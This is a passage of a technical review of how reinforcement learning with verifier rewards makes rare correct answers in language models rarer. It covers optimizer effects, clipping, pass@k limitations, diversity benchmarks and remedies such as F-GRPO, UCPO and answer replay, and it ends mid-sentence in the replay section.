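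| Entry linking answers 1 and 3 | Answer 1 (sampled) | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.8 | +0.131 | −0.379 | +0.061 |
| 0 (tabular model) | +0.155 | −0.395 | −0.195 |
| −0.8 | +0.179 | −0.411 | −0.451 |

The batch raises answer 1's logit by 0.30η, and an entry of +0.8 passes 0.24η of this on to answer 3, turning answer 3's loss into a gain. Answer 3 breaks even at an entry of about 0.61. With an entry of −0.8, it loses more than twice as much as in the tabular model.

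The kernel can change during training. According to *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022), it stays almost constant in very wide, suitably initialised networks trained with very small steps. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) credits Ren and Sutherland with confirming that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable in fine-tuned language models, which is a weaker property. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier work for often assuming that fine-tuning stays close to its linear approximation without measuring how close.

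### Small changes add up in long responses

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If every token's log-probability changes by 0.001, the effect on the whole response depends heavily on its length:

| Tokens in the response | Change in log p | Factor on p, exact | Factor on p, first order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +0.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
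| 200 | +0.2 | 1.22 | 1.20 |
| 2,000 | +2 | 7.4 | 3 |
| 2,000 | −2 | 0.14 | −1 |

In the last row, the first-order approximation gives a negative probability, even though no token's probability has changed by more than 0.1%. The calculation should therefore use log p for long responses.

Even for log p, the predicted change can have the wrong sign when an answer is long. The normalisation error at each token is never negative, so the errors add up. If the logit changes at each position have a standard deviation of 0.05, the prediction is too high by about 0.05²/2 = 0.00125 per token, or 2.5 over 2,000 tokens. A predicted rise of 2 in log p would then be a fall of 0.5.

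Length matters most when the token changes share a sign. If each change is randomly +0.001 or −0.001, their sum over 2,000 tokens is typically only about 0.045.

### When responses fall but their answer rises

Any single long response has almost no probability. If each of its 2,000 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 10⁻⁹². Making that response ten times as likely barely changes the probability of its answer. Training on sampled responses therefore changes an answer's probability almost entirely by changing the probabilities of other responses.

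To first order, the change in an answer's log-probability is the average change over all the responses that give it, weighted by their shares of the answer's probability. For larger changes this average is too low. Suppose nine tenths of an answer's probability belongs to terse responses and a tenth to detailed ones. Training lowers log p by 1 for each terse response and raises it by 2.5 for each detailed one. The average change is −0.65, but the answer's probability is multiplied by

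0.9 × e^(−1) + 0.1 × e^(2.5) = 1.55

Most of the old responses have become much rarer while their answer has become 55 per cent more likely. The general relation is exact:

**average change in log p of the old responses = change in log p(answer) − KL**

where KL is the divergence from the old distribution over the answer's responses to the new one. The same relation holds if we replace "answer" with "all correct responses". A fall in the likelihood of old correct responses is therefore weak evidence that the model has become less likely to answer correctly.

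### Interference between questions

In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) study how training on some questions affects others. They define interference as the average change, over one update, in the log-likelihood of correct responses to questions from the whole training set. Negative interference means that the update made those responses less likely on average. They also track the average squared change, which measures how strongly an update affects responses outside its batch, whether it makes them more or less likely.

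The researchers measured changes in likelihood because calculating the influences directly would have taken too much compute. They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with verifier rewards on about 40,000 mathematics problems. They drew four responses to each training question from the original model and tracked the likelihood of those responses as training went on.

Average pass@1 on four benchmarks rose steadily, but pass@256 fell below the original model's score after about 300 steps and kept falling. Over the same period, the original model's correct responses became less likely, interference became more negative, and the squared changes grew. Across pairs of checkpoints, Nguyen and colleagues found a strong correlation between interference and the fall in pass@128.

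They explain this with a "winner-take-all" effect. Questions that the model already answers well provide most of the correct samples and so most of the learning signal. A question whose samples are all wrong provides no learning signal under GRPO, so the probability of its correct answers changes only through training on other questions. If that training tends to lower the probability, the correct answers become even rarer.

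The model did not train on the benchmark questions, so the fall in pass@256 must come from shared parameters. The likelihood measurements are harder to interpret because a change in style can outweigh an improvement in correctness. If the total probability of correct responses rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the average log-likelihood of the old correct responses rises by 0.59. But a change in style that lowers it by 0.001 per token subtracts 1.0 over 1,000 tokens, so the measure would show negative interference even though the model had improved. Growing squared changes in log-probability don't prove that the model is failing to distinguish between questions either, because a token's log-probability has a larger gradient when the token is unlikely, and the old responses were becoming less likely.

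### How Adam treats rare outputs

Language-model training usually uses Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam averages the gradient over recent batches and divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its past gradients. Samples therefore keep affecting the model after their own update. The division also changes the inner product in the first-order formula and can reverse its sign.

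Adaptive optimizers such as Adam can also create a bias against rare outputs. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) examines the last layer of a model trained on fixed data. Most training steps lower a rare token's logit slightly, and the steps where the token appears raise it by much more. Adam divides each update by a running average of recent gradient size. This divisor is largest when the token has just appeared, so it shrinks the large increase. It then decays until the token next appears, so the small decreases count for more and more.

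Kar calculates where gains and losses balance for RMSProp, which is Adam without the averaging of gradients, when a token appears at regular intervals. If q is the token's frequency in the data and B the number of tokens in a batch, the model's probability p for a rare token settles near

**p/q = κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1)), with κ = (1 − β₂)/(qB)**

The setting β₂ controls how long the size of past gradients affects the optimizer's updates, and values closer to 1 make the effect last longer. At κ = 1 the token gets 77 per cent of its true frequency, and at κ = 10 it gets only 3 per cent. A smaller learning rate doesn't remove this bias. Plain gradient descent doesn't have it and balances at p = q.

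Kar then trained a small language model on data from a known distribution. For tokens expected less than once in 20 batches, the average of log(p/q) was −2.72 under Adam with β₂ = 0.95, or about a fifteenth of the correct probability. With β₂ = 0.999 it was −0.06. Plain gradient descent with momentum gave −0.22, which Kar attributes to incomplete training. The formula predicted −1.60 for β₂ = 0.95, so it understates the bias when tokens arrive at random.

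In plain self-training, the target frequency q always equals the model's own probability p, which is the condition under which a rare token's logit falls in Kar's calculation. This suggests that Adam can turn the zero drift of plain self-training into a steady decline. In a tabular model with batches of 64, an answer with probability 0.0001 has a κ of 7.8 when β₂ is 0.95 and 0.16 when β₂ is 0.999.

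A real answer is less affected than this calculation implies, because it has no logit of its own. For example, 29 may be a rare answer to one question, but its tokens are common in other text. Kar's result applies most directly to tokens that are rare across all the training data. It does not establish whether the bias is measurable in large language models.

### Clipping and repeated updates

With GRPO's common clipping limit of 0.2, a token stops contributing once its probability has risen by more than 20 per cent in a response with a positive advantage, or fallen by more than 20 per cent in a response with a negative advantage.

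The upper limit affects rare tokens most. A token with probability 0.001 reaches the limit when its logit rises by 0.18, while a token at 0.8 needs a rise of 1.8 and a token above 0.83 can never reach it. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that clipping mainly affected low-probability tokens in the first ten steps of a GRPO run. The upper limit therefore limits how far rare tokens in correct responses can rise, while the lower limit stops rare tokens in wrong responses from falling further.

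Park and colleagues tested these effects on Qwen2.5-3B with AdamW. After one ordinary update, they copied the model and the optimizer's internal state, then changed only the clipping in the next update. The upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0015, and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006. Their first-order tabular theory had predicted both directions. It had also predicted that, under the ordinary gradient, the upper limit's effect would be 2.3 times as large as the lower limit's. The ratio in the AdamW test was 2.3 to 2.9. The comparison covers only one update, but it is good evidence that these predictions can hold when answers share parameters and the optimizer is AdamW.

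The limits take effect only after the first update on a batch, and many implementations split the batch into parts to make several updates. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with one, two or four updates per batch. Entropy fell with limits of 0.2 and rose when they raised the upper limit to 0.28, and more updates made both changes faster. More updates also increased the reward on the training questions, but average accuracy on related benchmarks improved by less than one percentage point and average pass@64 fell.

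### How accurate are the formulas in language models?

Most checks of first-order formulas in language models concern entropy, H = −Σ_i p_i log p_i. To first order, p_i changes by p_i(Δz_i − m), where m is the probability-weighted average logit change. Putting this into the definition of H gives

**change in H ≈ −Σ_i p_i (Δz_i − m) log p_i = −Cov(log p_i, Δz_i)**

Entropy falls when the logits of already likely tokens rise. For the batch containing only answer 1, with η = 1 and separate logits, the formula gives a change of −0.127, and the exact change is −0.139.

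In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use this covariance to explain why entropy falls during training, and report that it matched the measured entropy changes exactly. Hao and colleagues object that the estimate treats entropy as uniform across the questions in a batch, which is rarely true. Their formula works token by token and combines clipping, the advantage, the token's probability and the entropy at that position. They compared both estimates with the measured changes in three models. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) checked a covariance formula between successive checkpoints of 11 training runs. In *Beyond Entropy*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a similar formula for −log S2, a different measure of spread.

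| Source | What it compares or claims | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Covariance and entropy change | An exact match | Measured |
| Hao and colleagues | The estimate by Cui and colleagues and entropy change | Correlation of 0.00 to 0.05 | Measured |
| Hao and colleagues | Their own estimate and entropy change | Correlation of 0.39 to 0.42 | Measured |
| *Not All Entropy Is Equal* | Covariance and entropy change between checkpoints | Correlation of 0.97, median error of 12.7%, right direction in 42 of 44 cases | Measured |
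| Feng and colleagues | Predicted and actual change in −log S2 | Correlation above 0.95, average error below 0.02 | Reported as measured |
| Feng and colleagues | Error from interactions between logits | At most 5% of the change | Estimated |
| Feng and colleagues | Effect of shared parameters | Negligible | Asserted |

The correlations range from zero to almost one partly because the checks test different things. Feng and colleagues put the actual logit changes into their formula. This tests the softmax approximation, but not whether those changes can be predicted from the batch, which shared parameters and Adam complicate. The checkpoint comparison covers many updates at once, so noise in individual updates may average out. It also leaves out failed runs, where the approximation might do worse.

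Feng and colleagues derive the 5 per cent estimate from the second derivatives of −log S2, but their formula for these is wrong. For two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, it gives a second derivative of −0.53 with respect to the first token's logit, when the correct value is +0.13. The correct second derivatives are also bounded, so the error still shrinks with the square of the step, but this doesn't establish the 5 per cent figure.

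Hao and colleagues' estimate has a correlation of about 0.4 with the measured changes in entropy, so a straight-line fit explains only about 16 per cent of the variation in those changes. They call the estimate accurate because its mean squared error is only 0.0004 to 0.0008, but the error may be small because entropy changes so little in one step.

Even a good prediction of entropy is little help in predicting a rare answer's probability, because entropy can rise while that probability falls. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that raising a single logit increases entropy if the token's probability is below e^(−H), where H is the current entropy, and that all the other tokens then lose the same proportion of their probability. If answers 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, the threshold is 0.47. Raising answer 2's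 logit by 0.1 therefore increases entropy but lowers the probability of answer 3 from 0.050 to 0.049.

Rare tokens also contribute very little to entropy. If a token's probability falls from 0.001 to 0.0005, its term in the entropy sum shrinks by only 0.003, while the estimate by Hao and colleagues is typically off by 0.02 to 0.03. A correct token could therefore lose half its probability without visibly affecting such a check.

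## How much do rare correct answers lose in trained language models?

Training with verifier rewards usually makes already rare correct responses rarer, even when the model improves overall. How much rarer they become depends on the group size, the learning rate and the task. Much of the evidence is indirect, because most experiments measure pass@k, which doesn't track any particular answer.

### Group size and rare responses

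Plyusov and colleagues come closest to measuring the loss directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 39,000 mathematics problems, using five group sizes, and tested each model on six benchmarks with 1,024 samples per problem. They also had the untrained model answer 256 of the training questions 800 times each. From the correct responses, they took the 1 per cent with the lowest average log-probability per token, 1,263 in all, and measured how much less likely these became. In the last column, a higher number means a larger loss:

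| Group size N | Pass@1, mathematics | Pass@256, mathematics | Rise in negative log-likelihood of rare correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 10.9 | 70.5 | – |
| 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 36.4 | 71.1 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 38.4 | 67.5 | 0.66 |
| 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 | 0.52 |

The last column is the most direct evidence because it compares the same initially rare correct responses before and after training. Pass@256 only measures whether any of 256 samples is correct. With groups of 2, pass@256 rose above the untrained model's score even though the rare correct responses became less likely.

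If the rise of 0.68 is an average per token, like the score used to select the responses, training roughly halved the typical probability of each token. A 500-token response would then be about 10¹⁴⁸ times less likely. Any single long response had almost no probability before training, so the drop is less serious than it sounds. The 1,263 responses were 1 per cent of the correct ones, so the untrained model must have been right in about 62 per cent of its attempts at these questions. Many of the rare responses were therefore probably unusual ways of reaching a common answer, and the measurement doesn't show that the answers themselves became rarer.

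Plyusov and colleagues link the low point at N = 8 to their formula for active updates that miss a rare set. Under that formula, small groups preserve rare answers because they often leave the model unchanged. But with groups of 2, pass@1 rose 25 points, nearly as much as with groups of 8, so the model had clearly learned a lot.

The learning rate matters too. Cutting it by about a third at N = 8 raised pass@256 from 64.1 to 69.2 and slightly improved pass@1. This gain is most of the difference between groups of 8 and groups of 32. The drop from N = 2 to N = 8 appears on all six benchmarks, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one test. The exact shape of the curve is less certain, because each group size has only one reported result.

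### A simulation and a maze

Plyusov and colleagues could track every correct answer in a simulation they adapted from Liu and colleagues, in which 10,000 of 128,000 possible answers were correct. One correct answer started with a probability of 0.00047 and the others with 0.000063 each, for a total of 0.63. The researchers measured the share of this total that the correct answers kept, without letting one answer's gains offset another's losses.

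The total probability of a correct answer rose at every group size, but the retained share was higher with very small or very large groups and fell sharply at sizes in between. It stayed close to 1 throughout only with groups of 131,072, which miss a typical correct answer about 0.03 per cent of the time.

The simulation is weaker evidence about the cause. It uses the surrogate objective with the extra factor p_i, which understates the direct push from a rare correct sample. Plain gradient ascent also can't produce the collapse at the stated settings, because with a step size of 0.01 and no starting probability above 0.0005, no logit could move by more than about 0.01 in 1,000 steps. The simulation must have rescaled the gradient, perhaps with Adam, which can itself push rare outputs down.

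In the maze experiment, each maze had a single correct answer, the shortest path written as a sequence of moves. A transformer with about 3 million parameters first learned from example paths and then trained with GRPO for 20,000 steps. On 256 held-out mazes, pass@k at large k often fell early in training and recovered later. The fall can't have come from probability moving between correct answers, because each maze had only one.

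The tabular model can't explain it either, because in that model a question's only correct answer gains probability on average. Training on some mazes must have made the trained model worse at others through their shared parameters.

At the end of training, the GRPO models solved between 65.6 and 75.8 per cent of the mazes with one sample, depending on group size, and between 67.3 and 76.9 per cent with 256 samples. Because these ranges are so close, the models must have solved most mazes almost every time and most of the others almost never. Final pass@256 rose with group size, except for a small dip between 32 and 64, so the low point at N = 8 doesn't appear in the maze results.

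### Counting distinct solutions

Most mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer, so they can't show whether a model has lost one of several ways to solve a problem. d'Aliberti and colleagues built ModeBench to measure this. Its tasks have many correct solutions, and a program checks each response and identifies which solution it gives:

| Task | Two responses count as the same solution if they have the same… | Known solutions per problem, easiest level |
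|---|---|---|
| Colour a graph | colour at every vertex | 6.3 |
| Reach a target number by arithmetic | expression, ignoring the order of sums and products | 4.5 |
| Write a Python function that finds factors | outputs on a fixed list of inputs | 229 |
| Solve an equation step by step | sequence of intermediate equations | 5 |
| Plan a snack | set of ingredients | 18 |

Counting the distinct correct solutions in a batch can hide the loss of rare ones, because the count also rises when the model is right more often. In the earlier prime-number example, successful training raised the probability of 23 from 0.30 to 0.68 and that of 29 from 0.10 to 0.12. The expected number of distinct primes in eight samples rose from 1.51 to 1.64, even though the correct answers became more concentrated on 23.

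d'Aliberti and colleagues therefore use the chance that two correct responses give different solutions. If q_c is solution c's share of the correct probability,

**diversity = 1 − Σ_c q_c²**

This is 1 minus the collision probability, calculated among correct responses only. In the prime-number example it falls from 0.375 to 0.255.

Qwen2.5-3B was trained on each of the five tasks with five random seeds and three methods: GRPO, Dr. GRPO (which leaves out the division by the standard deviation) and MaxRL (which gives correct samples more weight when they are rare). **Diversity fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of task and method.** On the Python task, the untrained model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way, but after training with Dr. GRPO it did so for as few as 22.

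Even with 64 responses per problem, Dr. GRPO lowered diversity on graph colouring and snack planning in all three models tested, for every seed. This is the clearest evidence that training with a verifier concentrates a model's correct solutions, because the program determines which solutions count as different and the measure doesn't depend on accuracy. But the tasks require short answers without written reasoning, so the size of the effect may differ on long mathematical solutions.

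Seven leading models from 2026 also concentrated their answers heavily on a few solutions. Their average diversity ranged from 0.14 for Claude Opus 5 to 0.32 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.5 equally likely solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol coloured the harder graphs correctly in all 1,024 attempts, but two responses to the same problem gave the same colouring 95 per cent of the time. Choosing evenly among the valid colourings would have produced a match about 19 per cent of the time. On the hardest Python problems tested, 512 attempts produced an average of 1.3 solutions out of about 355.

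We can't attribute this concentration to reinforcement learning, because there are no measurements of the same models before it. The prompts also asked for a single answer, so a model that always gives the same one is following instructions. Prompt wording also affects how varied the answers are. When d'Aliberti and colleagues removed hints about the order of operations from the equation task, GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly one more distinct solution per eight correct responses.

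### Wider groups and longer training

To test more sampling as a remedy, d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with Dr. GRPO on 50 per cent more samples. Their standard run made eight passes over the data with groups of 16, and average diversity afterwards was 0.004. It was 0.013 when they increased the passes to twelve, and 0.008 when they instead increased the group size to 24. Pass@8 was about 44 per cent in all three cases.

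This result differs from the sweep by Plyusov and colleagues, where larger groups recovered much of the lost pass@256, but the increase in group size was much smaller here. Going from 16 to 24 responses lowers the chance that a group misses an answer with probability 0.01 from 85 to 79 per cent, while going from 8 to 32, as in the sweep, lowers it from 92 to 72 per cent. The smaller model had also lost nearly all its diversity by the end of the standard run, when only about one group in six contained both correct and wrong responses. Groups of 24 raised that share only slightly.

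The two experiments also measured different things. Larger groups reduce noise and the number of misses, which can help a model keep solving a question and raise pass@256. But they don't remove the average drift towards the most common correct solution, which lowers diversity at any group size. A fair test would increase the group size at least fourfold on ModeBench, starting before diversity has collapsed.

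### Does training narrow the model or extend it?

The loss of rare answers is part of a wider dispute about what verifier rewards do. Yue and colleagues found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) that trained models often beat their base models with one sample per problem but solved fewer problems with many samples. They concluded that training mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. *ProRL* and *BroRL*, also from 2025, argued that training can extend what a model can solve if it runs longer or draws much larger groups of samples.

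*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) provides some of the best recent evidence for narrowing. It divides the gains from training into finishing responses within the token limit, solving familiar problems more reliably, and solving new problems. The gain from new problems was very small. Even counting problems that the base model had failed with some attempts unfinished, the net gain exceeded 0.02 only for ProRL v2 with a limit of 8,000 tokens. Most of the reasoning steps that seemed new also appeared in the base models' own samples. A human reader confirmed ten such steps in a random sample, and nine of them appeared in the base model's other attempts.

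That is good evidence that the trained models used familiar steps, but it doesn't show whether the base model could combine them. If a solution needs five independent steps and the base model gets each one right in 5 per cent of its attempts, it gets all five right about once in three million attempts. A model that has learned to combine them regularly has gained an ability that sampling from the base model could hardly provide.

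Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, sorts questions by how often the base model solves them and finds that the losses concentrate on "boundary" questions, which it solves between about 0.2 and 10 per cent of the time. One would expect this, since the model has a large margin on easier questions and almost nothing to lose on harder ones. Zhou used separate samples to group the questions and to measure the base model's performance, so the pattern isn't simply an artefact of how he selected the questions.

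Zhou's explanation is that training concentrates the model's probability on fewer answers before it has sampled the rare correct ones often enough. Missing samples explain why training doesn't make such an answer more likely, but not why the answer becomes less likely. If a question has only one correct answer, the decrease has to come from training on other questions, as in the maze, and Zhou's account includes this effect. His tests sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and discarded the least likely tokens, so an answer that had merely become rarer could disappear from the results.

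The strongest recent evidence that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can solve comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), a controlled study with 80 test problems at five levels of difficulty. The base model could not practically solve the hardest problems even with 1,024 attempts each, while the model trained with reinforcement learning solved them reliably within 16. This difference is too large to come from sampling luck. Fine-tuning on correct samples alone improved faster at first but then levelled off. Because the study used a specially designed task, it shows that extension is possible but not how common it is in ordinary training.

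Other evidence for extension is weaker. *PRISM* (2026) tracked programming problems that a model had failed in all 16 attempts before reinforcement learning, and found that its success rate on them rose steadily during training. But a model that solves a problem 17 per cent of the time fails 16 attempts in a row about once in 20, so the model could probably already solve some of these problems occasionally. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which introduced MaxRL, reports three problems that its trained model solved but the base model and a GRPO-trained model did not. That is a very small sample, although the other two models also assigned low probability to the successful solutions.

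Part of the disagreement is about what "beyond the base model" means. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* points out that any sequence of tokens has a nonzero probability under any language model, so asking whether training goes beyond the base model only makes sense for a limited number of attempts. Raising a solution's probability from one in a billion to one in ten is strictly only reweighting, but for anyone using the model it is a new ability.

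When a model almost never samples a correct solution, every attempt at a question may fail. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training then needs some outside structure before rewards become informative. Easier questions can provide that structure if what the model learns on them carries over to harder ones. Shared parameters make this transfer possible, although they did damage in the maze.

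The evidence suggests that standard training on mathematics mostly makes a model's existing abilities more reliable, often with some loss of rare solutions, but that it can extend those abilities when the model learns the parts of harder problems from easier ones. Much of this evidence comes from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, so we can infer little from it about what the leading laboratories achieve with far larger models and longer training.

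### What pass@k cannot show

Pass@k has been the main evidence in this dispute, but it is not a sensitive test for lost answers. If a model fails a question 256 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 1.2 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Pass@k can also miss large losses, since an answer whose probability falls from 0.30 to 0.03 still appears in almost every set of 256 samples.

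Small test sets add more uncertainty. *What Broke & Why* (2026) says reinforcement learning "does not expand" what a model can solve, and reports that Qwen3-14B's pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633 after training. On a set of 30 problems, that is one fewer problem solved, 19 instead of 20.

Selecting problems by their results creates a further bias. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found eight problems that neither the base model nor the trained model solved in 16 attempts, but that a third set-up solved at least once. That set-up solved them 9.4 per cent of the time in the original samples and 3.6 per cent of the time with 256 samples per problem. The first figure was too high because the problems had been selected partly on the basis of lucky successes in those samples. The study therefore doesn't count them as newly solvable.

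Lucky guesses can make a base model look more capable than it is. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23 per cent of the time. On a multiple-choice question with four options, they would almost certainly include it.

This may have had a large effect on one of the results by Plyusov and colleagues. They also tested their models outside mathematics, on IFEval (following instructions), SynLogic (logic puzzles) and GPQA Diamond (multiple-choice science questions with four options). These are the pass@256 scores before and after GRPO with groups of 8:

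| Test | Untrained model | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 78.8 | 70.3 |
| SynLogic | 39.7 | 51.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 93.8 | 46.2 |
| Average of all three | 70.7 | 55.9 |
| Average without GPQA Diamond | 59.3 | 60.8 |

On GPQA Diamond, the untrained model was right in only 4.2 per cent of single attempts, far below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. It probably often failed to give a valid answer, and otherwise guessed widely enough to hit the right option at least once in 256 attempts. After training, its single-attempt score rose to 11.3 per cent, but its answers varied less. The apparent loss of 48 points may therefore be mostly a loss of random guesses. If GPQA Diamond is excluded, the average across tests no longer falls.

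Even that average hides a loss, as in the earlier two-question example. It rises by 1.5 points because a gain of 11.6 points on logic puzzles outweighs a loss of 8.5 on following instructions. Finding such losses within a single test requires results for each question, with enough samples before and after training to tell a real change from luck.

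## Which changes to training keep rare correct answers?

The most dependable remedy in published tests is to store correct answers and keep training on them, because the model then doesn't have to sample an answer again for training to reinforce it. Reweighting fresh samples can also help, but it does little for an answer that rarely appears in a batch. When a majority vote replaces the verifier, a bonus for rare answers can keep the model sampling them, though single-sample accuracy may drop sharply.

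### Smaller updates on easy questions

F-GRPO, the method that Plyusov and colleagues propose, multiplies every GRPO advantage in a group by

**g = (1 − q)^γ**

where q is the fraction of the group that is correct. With γ = 0.5 and groups of 8, the factor is 0.94 if one sample is correct, 0.71 if four are and 0.35 if seven are. Questions that the model already answers well therefore change it less.

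On a single question in the tabular softmax model, this factor, like GRPO's division by the standard deviation, changes the speed of training but not its average direction. A rare correct answer has therefore lost as much probability by the time the model reaches a given accuracy as it would have without the factor. d'Aliberti and colleagues prove that MaxRL also has the same average direction as Dr. GRPO and differs only in speed.

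Any benefit must therefore come from moving the model less, reducing noise, or changing how questions affect each other through shared parameters. The maze experiment, where each question has only one correct answer, suggests the last of these. In that experiment, F-GRPO with γ = 0.5 raised final pass@1 from 65.6–75.8 per cent to 74.4–93.6 per cent, depending on group size.

For language models, the most useful comparison is with simpler remedies. Plyusov and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with groups of 8 in every case:

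| Training | Pass@1, mathematics | Pass@256, mathematics | Pass@256, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 | 70.5 | 70.7 |
| GRPO | 37.3 | 64.1 | 55.9 |
| GRPO, lower learning rate | 37.8 | 69.2 | 57.9 |
| GRPO, entropy bonus | 37.8 | 69.5 | 59.9 |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 37.2 | 72.0 | 60.0 |
| F-GRPO | 38.6 | 70.3 | 63.3 |
| Differential smoothing | 37.7 | 73.8 | 68.3 |

The lower learning rate matches the average reduction in F-GRPO's advantages. On mathematics, it produces 5.1 of the 6.2 points that F-GRPO gains in pass@256, so most of that gain probably comes from smaller updates. On the other tests, it produces only 2.0 of 7.4 points. Differential smoothing adjusts the training signal differently for correct and wrong responses. It and the KL penalty keep more coverage on mathematics than F-GRPO, with slightly lower pass@1.

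F-GRPO needs no extra samples. Across three models and three training methods (GRPO and its variants DAPO and CISPO), it raised pass@256 on mathematics by 0.3 to 8.1 points without lowering average pass@1. When Lochab and colleagues compared it with their own method, it again improved coverage, raising pass@64 by 1.5 to 3.2 points, but it lowered pass@1 by 0.7 to 2.7 points.

### Larger weights for rare correct answers

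Sinha and colleagues change the balance between answers directly, by dividing each reward by the probability of the answer that earned it. An answer with probability p_i appears in proportion to p_i, and the division cancels this factor. The expected logit change becomes

**Δz_i = η (r_i − p_i R)**

where R is the sum of the rewards of all possible answers. The change is zero when p_i = r_i / R, so each answer's share is proportional to its reward. With rewards of 1 and 0, all correct answers end up equally likely.

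If a model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.50 and 0.02 and one wrong answer a probability of 0.48, the expected logit changes are 0 for the common correct answer, +0.96η for the rare one and −0.96η for the wrong one. The log-ratio of the common correct answer's probability to the rare one's therefore falls by 0.96η, whereas the ordinary gradient raises it by 0.23η.

Making each answer's probability proportional to its reward is less attractive when wrong answers earn partial credit. A thousand poor answers with a reward of 0.01 each would together get ten times the probability of a single correct answer with a reward of 1.

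In practice, nobody knows an answer's exact probability, so the method estimates it as the fraction of samples in the group that give that answer. Each distinct correct answer in the group then receives the same total reward, however often it appears. But an answer missing from the group receives nothing. One that appears once in a group of 16 has its reward multiplied by 16, even if its true probability is 0.001 and the factor should be 1,000. On average, such an answer receives only 1.6 per cent of the intended reward.

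The method also has no effect on questions with only one correct answer, because all correct samples in a group get the same enlarged reward. GRPO cancels the enlargement when it divides by the standard deviation.

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark whose problems have many valid answers. They measured the percentage of valid answers that a trained model found:

| Task | GRPO | Inverse-probability scaling |
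|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0 | 43.9 |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6 | 90.0 |
| Boolean programs | 9.5 | 60.7 |

These gains are large, but they depend on the settings in ways that are hard to predict. To avoid extreme weights, the method clips the estimated probability so that it never falls below a minimum. On the causal task, raising this minimum from 0.1 to 0.2 improved the result from 27.5 to 42.0 per cent with groups of 8, but lowered it from 35.3 to 25.6 per cent with groups of 32. Sinha and colleagues recommend mild clipping, but their best result used the highest minimum they tried.

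The method preserves variety only in what it counts as an answer. In the grid with two equally rewarded destinations, it kept the model going to both, but the model still settled on a few paths to each.

### Equal treatment of correct answers

Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), from Lochab and colleagues, adds a penalty for unequal shares to the objective:

**L = log P − τ · KL(u ‖ q)**

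Here P is the total probability of correct answers, q gives each correct answer's share of P, and u gives them equal shares. Lochab and colleagues prove that for any positive τ, the only optimum has P = 1 and makes all correct answers equally likely.

In the tabular model, the exact gradient gives, for two correct answers i and j,

change in log(p_i / p_j) = η (p_i − p_j)(1 − τ − P) / P

So the gap between the more common answer and the rarer one grows until P reaches 1 − τ, then shrinks. With τ = 0.2, it starts to shrink once the model is right 80 per cent of the time.

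The update that Lochab and colleagues use in training differs from this gradient. It takes the total advantage that GRPO gives the n correct samples in a group and divides it among them, with sample k receiving the fraction

w_k = (1 − τ)/n + τ · v_k / Σ_j v_j

where v_k is one over the sample's probability. The total push towards correct answers stays the same, while rarer samples get more of it.

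This weaker version can slow the growth of the more common correct answer's lead but can't shrink that lead on average, at least with two correct answers in the tabular model. The first part of w_k favours the more common answer as GRPO does, at 1 − τ times the strength. The second part would at best split its push equally between the two answers, but in many groups the rare answer is missing and gets no push. The lead therefore still grows on average, at no less than 1 − τ times the rate under GRPO. When every sample in a group is correct, UCPO has no advantage to redistribute. The optimality theorem applies to the objective but not to this update.

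UCPO's measured results depend on the task. On five mathematics benchmarks, it raised average pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 points over GRPO in three models, while the change in pass@1 ranged from −2.0 to +0.2. Correct responses also shared fewer equations with one another. On ModeBench, d'Aliberti and colleagues set UCPO's one coefficient to 0.2, and average diversity rose by at most 0.02 over Dr. GRPO. They hadn't tuned the coefficient for the benchmark, but the tabular calculation also predicts a small effect at this value.

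UCPO may work differently on long mathematical responses because v_k uses the probability of a whole response. If the log-probabilities of two correct responses differ by 20, their inverse weights differ by a factor of almost 500 million. Applied literally, the formula gives nearly all of the τ part to the least likely correct response in the group. This encourages unusual responses, even if they contain neither a rare answer nor a different method.

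### Replaying stored answers

All these weights depend on the model sampling the rare answer. Replay removes this dependence by storing a correct response and training on it later. Stale samples have a similar benefit, but only while training continues on the old batch.

In the replay method of d'Aliberti and colleagues, each training question has a buffer. When the model first gives a correct solution, the method stores that response, and it ignores later copies of the same solution. If the buffer holds k solutions, the replay loss is

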